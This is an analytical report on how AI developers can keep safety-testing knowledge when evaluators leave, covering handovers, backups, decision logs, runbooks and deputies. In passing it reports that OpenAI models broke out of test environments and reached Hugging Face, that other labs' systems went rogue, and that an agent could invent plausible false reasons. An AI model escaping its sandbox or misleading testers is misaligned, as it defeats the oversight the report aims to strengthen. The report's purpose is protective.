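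Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift: pressure to produce, confidence based on past success, divisions within the organisation that keep information from decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They think all four are present in AI developers. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) had already drawn attention to an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI.

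The Challenger case is a warning against relying on retention alone. The engineers who understood the seals were still there, took part in the discussion and lost the argument, so a retention bonus would have changed nothing. Turnover could also speed or slow the drift toward lax standards. A newcomer may accept a lax standard because nobody mentions that it used to be stricter, or may be the first person to find it odd. Barkett and colleagues did not measure either effect.

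The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its argument. It draws its cases from disasters with unusually thorough records, so they show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because engineers can inspect a worn seal, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. The paper counts public resignations by safety researchers as a sign of drift, but concedes that they could also occur at companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

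Barkett and colleagues suggest telling drift from learning by checking whether a company revises its safety policy after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* contains changes of both kinds. OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model because it had concluded that the method was flawed, which looks like learning. It also added a response to competition, saying it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk.

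Other critics doubt the comparison with nuclear technology in particular, objecting that software is intangible, that AI changes faster and that private companies control it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use the comparison and found that it can help despite such differences, partly by showing which nuclear policies would not work for AI. The objections matter much less for a handover between two testers than for treaty verification. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) avoids the arms race analogy by comparing AI developers with operators of nuclear power plants, which it finds the most direct parallel among the industries it examines.

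*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that superintelligence would bring changes far beyond those of ordinary technologies. If so, methods from older industries may be inadequate, but they would still have some use, because a successor would need to know which version of a model to test.

### Differences that change the remedies

Methods go out of date much faster in AI. By August 2026, 16 months after publishing its framework, OpenAI was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These steps followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

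If half of what a tester knows goes out of date each year, a tester who has learned steadily for five years has about 1.4 years' worth of current knowledge, and one who has learned for two years has about 1.1. On that assumption, a developer gains little from a tester's third, fourth and fifth years, and should worry most about losing whoever has worked on the current tests. Knowledge of failures may last longer, as the study of rocket launches found, so developers should document failures most carefully.

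AI developers also have few accidents to learn from. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "an unprecedented incident", and executives at other AI companies pressed it for details. Records are starting to accumulate. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and Anthropic and Meta have said that their own systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. For some years, though, testers' files will consist mainly of their own company's near misses.

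Competition from rival employers also makes departures from AI companies harder to predict. Nuclear specialists often retire on a date they have told their managers, but AI companies hire from one small pool of researchers, as Axios notes, and a rival can make an offer at any time. A developer therefore has to prepare for each departure before anyone resigns.

Developers may restrict access to some records because a detailed test for weapons knowledge can itself be dangerous, or because they want to hide their methods from competitors. In a history of early nuclear policy reviewed by Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberations. If only its author may open a document, the knowledge in it can also be lost when the author leaves, as if it had never been written down. At least two people should have access to each restricted file, and the rest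 of the safety team should know that it exists and whom to ask about it.

### Keeping people in safety posts

Developers already offer very large sums to compete for staff, but Axios reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to choose their own technical approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that some recruits now come for the money rather than the mission. Such recruits may also leave if a competitor offers them more.

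The board's pay committee could make shares for safety staff vest over a longer period, so that those who leave early forfeit more of them. The evidence that this works is weak. Higher pay barely affected turnover among registered nurses in nursing homes, and nobody appears to have tested deferred pay on safety researchers.

The main objection to making shares vest later is that it can keep people at a company when they ought to leave and speak out. A tester with shares worth $4 million might discover a serious problem after 30 months. If the shares vest monthly over four years, she gives up $1.5 million by resigning. If they all vest at the end of the four years, she gives up $4 million. Later vesting would keep her at the company partly by making it more expensive to resign in protest, and public resignations are one of the few ways outsiders learn about problems.

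A payment for completing a handover would do less harm. The company would pay safety staff who gave three months' notice and finished the agreed work, regardless of why they left or what they said publicly afterwards. It would get the time with the expert that it most needs, without having to persuade an unhappy person to stay for years. The payment would not help with sudden dismissals, and managers might not want an angry employee to keep access to sensitive systems for three months.

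Research directors could also let testers rise in pay and rank without becoming managers. Otherwise promotion, like resignation, can take an expert away from testing. The change would cost little beyond the higher salaries. The English hospital programme included better promotion prospects and reduced nurse turnover slightly, but trusts that chose other measures had similar results. A senior title may also mean little if the tester has no say over launches.

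Reserved research time should appeal to people who want freedom in their work, and it might produce better tests. For a team of ten, one day a week takes up as much staff time as two full-time posts. No trial shows that it keeps safety staff from leaving. Managers might also cancel the research day whenever a launch is close, so the research lead would need to schedule it and publish how often it was cancelled.

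Giving safety staff real authority may matter more than any of these practices. Kroll and colleagues think that leading experts choose employers partly by whether they seem serious about safety. They cite a precedent from the technology industry, site reliability engineering, in which specialists keep large internet services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, which is called its error budget. Once the service has used up that budget, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but the culture deliberately makes this difficult, and they have to hold a review afterwards.

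An AI developer's chief executive could set a similar rule that a launch must wait until someone competent has completed every required safety test. Overruling this would require a signed explanation, a copy to the board and a review within a month. Barkett and colleagues similarly propose that safety objections get a written answer and go to someone outside the management chain that wants to launch.

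Such rules are little burden until they delay a launch, when the burden may be large. The objection is that reliability engineers can make their case more easily. Downtime loses the company money, so executives have a reason to keep the agreement, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

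### How many people should know each test

Developers can also keep a skill by training a second or third person in it, which works even if the first person can't be persuaded to stay. SignalFire's retention figure for OpenAI implies that 33% of staff leave within two years. At that rate, if people leave independently, the chance of losing everyone who can run a test within two years is 33% when one person can run it, about 11% when two can and about 4% when three can.

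| People who can run the test | Chance of losing all of them in two years, if they leave independently | Chance if there is also a 10% risk that they all leave together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 33% |
| Two | 11% | 16% |
| Three | 4% | 12% |

At these percentages, a team with 20 tests would lose an average of about 6.6 tests if each has one holder, 2.2 if each has two, and 0.7 if each has three.

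The last column assumes a 10% chance that the whole group leaves at once, perhaps to found a company or because of a reorganisation. To keep each person's total risk at 33%, the chance of leaving separately has to be about 26% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.256 ≈ 0.33). The risk of losing both members of a pair is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.256², or 16%. A third person lowers the risk of losing everyone only to 12%, and adding more people can't lower it below 10%. It is therefore better to have holders in different teams, under different managers, than several who work together and might leave with the same leader.

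These figures also assume that nobody replaces the people who leave. If a company with two holders trains a replacement within three months of any departure, it loses a test only if the other holder also leaves during those three months. If departures are independent, the chance of this over two years is about 4%, the same as with three holders and no replacements. A team that cannot spare a third person can get similar protection by quickly replacing whichever holder leaves.

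The team lead would choose the backups, and each might need two to four weeks to learn a difficult test. The best time to train them is between launches. As Kroll and colleagues recall, software managers learned long ago that adding programmers to a project often slows it down, because more people have to coordinate. The evidence for backups comes from nuclear practice and from accidents such as the Boeing door plug blowout. People forget what they do not practise, so each backup should run the test at least twice a year to count as a holder.

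### Records a successor can use

Software developers already have excellent records of what they changed, because their tools save every version of the code automatically. Kroll and colleagues point out that they are much worse at recording why. Engineers of physical systems often keep a design history file for decisions that affect safety. A safety team could keep a decision log for the same purpose, and whoever made a decision would spend about ten minutes on the entry. This is the entry that would have saved the fictional engineer's company from its mistake:

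| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Run the biology test on the version without refusal training |
| Reason | The finished model refuses many questions and the grading program marks refusals as wrong, so a low score may mean nothing |
| Rejected options | Rewording the questions: the model still refused about a third of them |
| Reconsider if | The grading program can separate refusals from wrong answers |

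The log should record rejected options because a successor under time pressure is likely to think of them too. It should also cover decisions to do nothing, such as leaving a threshold unchanged.

Each test also needs a runbook, with instructions detailed enough for a competent stranger to run the test. It should include the model version, the settings, the number of attempts a good result usually takes, and an old result for comparison. A runbook might take an expert a week to write and a few hours to update after each launch. The TEA laser is the main reason to be cautious about trusting a runbook, because the laser's builders did not know which details of their work mattered.

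Records of false alarms and failed safeguards let successors recognise a pattern across alerts that each look harmless. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before the models reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better records might have helped staff connect those signs, although the article does not attribute the failure to staff departures. Investigators would record what set off each alert, what they concluded and how sure they were. Debriefs after each launch, which are supported by good evidence, could supply much of the remaining information. However, a log of thousands of trivial alerts may hide the few that matter.

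Kroll and colleagues object to documentation more generally. They warn that documents can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from Michael Power, and that a large amount of irrelevant and incorrect paperwork can be worse than none. They give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff found that rising interest rates threatened its bonds. The staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. A perfect record of that decision would not have helped unless someone with the power to object had read it. Similarly, *Catastrophic Liability* cites a study which found that formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima allowed people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

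A rebuild test is a good defence against unusable documentation. A newcomer reruns an evaluation on an old model using only the documents, without help from the expert, who still works at the company. If three earlier runs scored between 0.59 and 0.65 and the newcomer gets 0.41, the instructions are missing something, and the expert can find out what. If the newcomer gets 0.62 after asking two questions, the answers go into the runbook. Each rebuild would take about a week of the newcomer's time and a day of the expert's, plus the cost of running the model.

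No trial has tested rebuilds at an AI developer, but each rebuild provides some evidence by showing whether the documents work. The main limitation is that a newcomer can reproduce a bad test perfectly. Anyone who rebuilt OpenAI's old method of judging safeguards would have got the expected score, even though the company later called the method flawed. Outside auditors could run some rebuilds and also question the method, although Brundage and colleagues are concerned that few organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI.

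### Covering a vacancy and merging teams

Every safety-critical role should have a named deputy with the authority to act when the holder is away. The chief executive would appoint the deputies and the board would keep the list. This mostly takes training time, and the holder's holiday is an easy chance to rehearse. The holder goes away for two weeks and answers no messages while the deputy runs the tests and meetings. Anything that has to wait for the holder's return is recorded as a gap to fix. However, a company may name someone who is too junior or too busy, as Nypro did before the Flixborough explosion.

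A developer could go further and ban launch decisions while a safety-critical role is vacant and no competent person is covering it. Flixborough is the best evidence for this rule, because a short delay there would probably have helped. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, whose duties included leading the technical strategy and execution of its Preparedness Framework (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). Under this rule, OpenAI could have kept launching models during the search if a qualified deputy had been doing that work.

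The rule costs the company weeks of sales if the deputy isn't ready and nothing if they are, so executives would be tempted to declare almost anyone competent. To make this harder, the company should write down the requirements before the post becomes vacant. For instance, it could require the deputy to have run each major test within the past year and taken part in two launch reviews. Someone outside the launch team should check that the deputy meets the requirements.

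Former staff can still help, as the Moscow physicist in the sapphire case did by checking his notebooks. A developer could pay former testers for a few hours a month for six months. Many will work for a rival, however, and companies guard their secrets closely. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI over claims that OpenAI extracted confidential information from prospective hires. The two employers could agree in advance on a short list of safety questions that the tester may answer. Each would gain something, since every developer both loses and hires such people.

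Developers also need to assess reorganisations before carrying them out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had a complete overview.

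Whichever account is right, an assessment of such a change would need to establish who compares results across subjects. A model with moderate ability in both biology and computer security might be more dangerous than a specialist in either subject realises. If only Jain sees all the results, the company now depends more on her and should train a deputy for that work. If several people see them, the new structure may be safer than one small team that could leave together. An assessor from outside the affected teams could interview the staff and write up the findings in one to three weeks. British nuclear practice supports doing this, as does the experiment in which shuffled groups lost the benefit of training together. The assessment is most likely to fail because executives have already decided and treat it as a formality.

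### A two-week handover plan

The head of dangerous-capability testing at a fictional developer resigns with two weeks' notice. A launch is due in four weeks. Her deputy has run most of the tests, but never the biology test.

| Day | What they do | What the company has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chief executive makes the deputy acting head, with the same power to delay a launch. The head and deputy list every test, who can run it and when the company next needs it. | Two tests that only the head can run: biology, due in four weeks, and a cybersecurity test, due in three months |
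| 2–4 | The deputy runs the biology test from the runbook on an old model. The head watches, and answers a question only after the deputy has written it down. | A score to compare with the old one, and 14 questions that the runbook should have answered |
| 5 | The head corrects the runbook, and a tester from another team tries the steps that went wrong. | A second person who has practised the hardest steps |
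| 6 | A colleague interviews the head about her most difficult launch, her worst false alarm and the decisions she nearly made differently. | A recording and new entries in the decision log |
| 7 | The head and deputy meet the classifier engineers, the outside testers and the board's safety committee together. | Contacts who know the deputy before there is an emergency |
| 8 | The deputy and another tester start the cybersecurity test while the head watches. | A list of what they still have to practise before it is due |
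| 9 | The head and deputy write a list of open risks. The deputy repeats each one back, and both sign. | A dated list, with a copy for someone outside the launch team |
| 10 | The deputy leads a rehearsal of the launch review, with the head arguing against approval. They agree on terms for later calls. | Calls booked for one month and three months after she leaves |

The plan starts with triage because ten days are too few to pass on everything. The cybersecurity test gets only one day because the deputy will have three more months to learn it. If the launch were a year away, the pair might spend most of that time on the interview and correcting older records.

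An entry on the list of open risks should be specific enough for the deputy to act on. For example, an entry might read, "The biology score may be too low, because we have tried only two ways of prompting the new model. The deputy will try ten more before the launch review, and will stop and call the outside virologist if any of them raises the score above 0.70." If the deputy thinks five would be enough, both opinions go on the list, because a signature that hid the disagreement would mislead the next reader. The practice of repeating the risks back comes from the I-PASS form, whose success at hospital shift changes supports using it here only indirectly.

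If the head needed years to learn to judge whether a model's laboratory plan would work, the deputy will not learn it in ten days. The list should mention this gap, and the company should bring in a specialist for that part of the review or postpone the launch.

The plan would take about four weeks of staff time, two each from the head and her deputy, plus a few days from others. If a specialist costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, four weeks cost about $77,000. The $2 million that OpenAI reportedly offered some people to stay would pay for about 26 such handovers. The plan fails completely if the company cuts off the head's access on the day she resigns, so the work for the first five days belongs in a yearly exercise, held while nobody is leaving.

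### AI agents as record keepers and as staff

An AI agent could do much of the clerical work of documentation and handover. It could draft a log entry after a meeting, ask a tester why she chose a threshold, and compare a new alert with several years of earlier ones. A successor could ask it questions at any hour without embarrassment. If agents also run the tests, their transcripts may be more complete than a busy person's notes.

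Such an agent is good at preserving knowledge that people have put into words, but it cannot retrieve a reason that nobody mentioned or reproduce the trust between two colleagues. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that language models give fluent but shallow answers unless they can draw on a company's history and decisions, and recommends collecting oral histories as well as documents. An interview with a departing tester is therefore more useful if an agent can search it later.

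If an agent has no record of why the threshold is 0.80, it may still give a plausible but false reason, and a newcomer could not tell. The agent should link every answer to a dated record, or reply that it has found none. The company also needs to keep the records in a form that people can read, because it will replace the model behind the agent, perhaps within months. A model under test should not be able to read or change the notes on how testers plan to catch it.

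Using agents to replace staff is riskier than using them as an extra check. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) explains that when a person and an AI both look for hazards, the system fails only if both miss the same one. It also cites evidence that AI helps more when it checks alongside a person than when it takes over. If the person and the agent each miss 10% of hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of hazards will get past both. If the agent also misses half of the hazards the person misses, 5% will get past both. If the company dismisses the person, the agent alone will miss 10%.

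Having a person present is not enough to get the lower figure. Kroll and colleagues report that people make poor backups for automation because those who are not in active control become complacent and lose track of what is happening. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road after both its software and its safety driver failed to recognise the danger in time. A tester who only approves an agent's reports could become just as inattentive, and after two years might no longer be able to run the test alone. As these testers leave, the company has fewer people who could discover that the agent is wrong, and less reason to notice the shortage because the reports keep arriving.

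As a partial remedy, people could run a random sample of the tests themselves, perhaps one in ten, without seeing the agent's results first. The team lead would compare the two sets of results and investigate any differences. This gives up some of the savings from automation, but it keeps people in practice and measures how often the agent makes mistakes.

### What developers already do

OpenAI has published the closest equivalents to some of these practices. Members of its Safety Advisory Group serve for one year, and the company's leaders may reappoint them to keep "continuity of knowledge and experience" while bringing in new people. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. These rules should leave successors a useful record. But the one-year terms would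 protect continuity better if they were staggered, so that leaders could not replace the whole group at once.

The group has less authority than the error-budget model would give it, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. OpenAI stated in 2025 that a board committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board, and expects this to strengthen the committee's work. A director with technical expertise can remember past decisions when staff change, although directors can leave too.

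The same 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority than continuous attempts to break the company's safeguards. Such attempts may find more flaws than an occasional drill, but a drill gives staff more practice in deciding who takes over when the usual person is missing.

Other companies' written promises are mostly about attitudes to risk. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve developers they assessed scored 10% or less on risk culture. Anthropic and G42 arguably had the strongest commitments to letting staff speak up, and xAI said it might survey employees about important future developments. Anthropic also promised regular security training. These measures could help managers hear about a problem before the person who noticed it leaves, but they do not prepare a successor. Developers may have unpublished handover practices.

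### Ranking the measures

Measures that take little staff time and have some relevant evidence come first in the ranking. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has tested any of the measures on departures from an AI safety team. The estimates of staff time are rough.

| Rank | Measure | Who does it | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named deputies and at least two holders for each test | Chief executive and team leads | 2–4 weeks of training per test, then regular practice | Accident investigations and nuclear practice |
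| 2 | Signed list of open risks, repeated back | Leaver and successor | About a day | Hospital trials, but of shift changes |
| 3 | Debriefs and records of failures and false alarms | Testers and investigators | Hours per launch or incident | Good for debriefs, indirect for records |
| 4 | Runbooks and rebuild tests | Expert and newcomer | 1–2 weeks per test | Case studies, plus the result of each rebuild |
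| 5 | Decision log | Whoever decides | Minutes per decision | Case studies |
| 6 | Overlap between leaver and successor | Head of safety | About 4 weeks per departure | Case studies, no trials |
| 7 | Assessment before a team merges or splits | Independent assessor | 1–3 weeks | Nuclear practice and laboratory experiments |
| 8 | No launch decision during an uncovered vacancy | Chief executive and board | Nothing if a deputy is ready, otherwise a delayed launch | One strong accident case |
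| 9 | Paid advice from former staff | Company and new employer | A few hours a month | Anecdotes |
| 10 | Authority, research time and promotion without management | Chief executive and research directors | Up to a fifth of staff time, and some delayed launches | Small effects in hospitals, statements by researchers |
| 11 | Longer vesting | Board's pay committee | Possibly millions of dollars per person | Weak, and it may discourage people from speaking out |

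Authority to stop a launch ranks low because its effect on retention is uncertain and it can be expensive. It is justified on other grounds, because a company can carry out the first nine measures perfectly and still ignore what its testers find. Deputies, records and handovers keep the company able to detect a dangerous model, but someone also needs the power to stop its launch.
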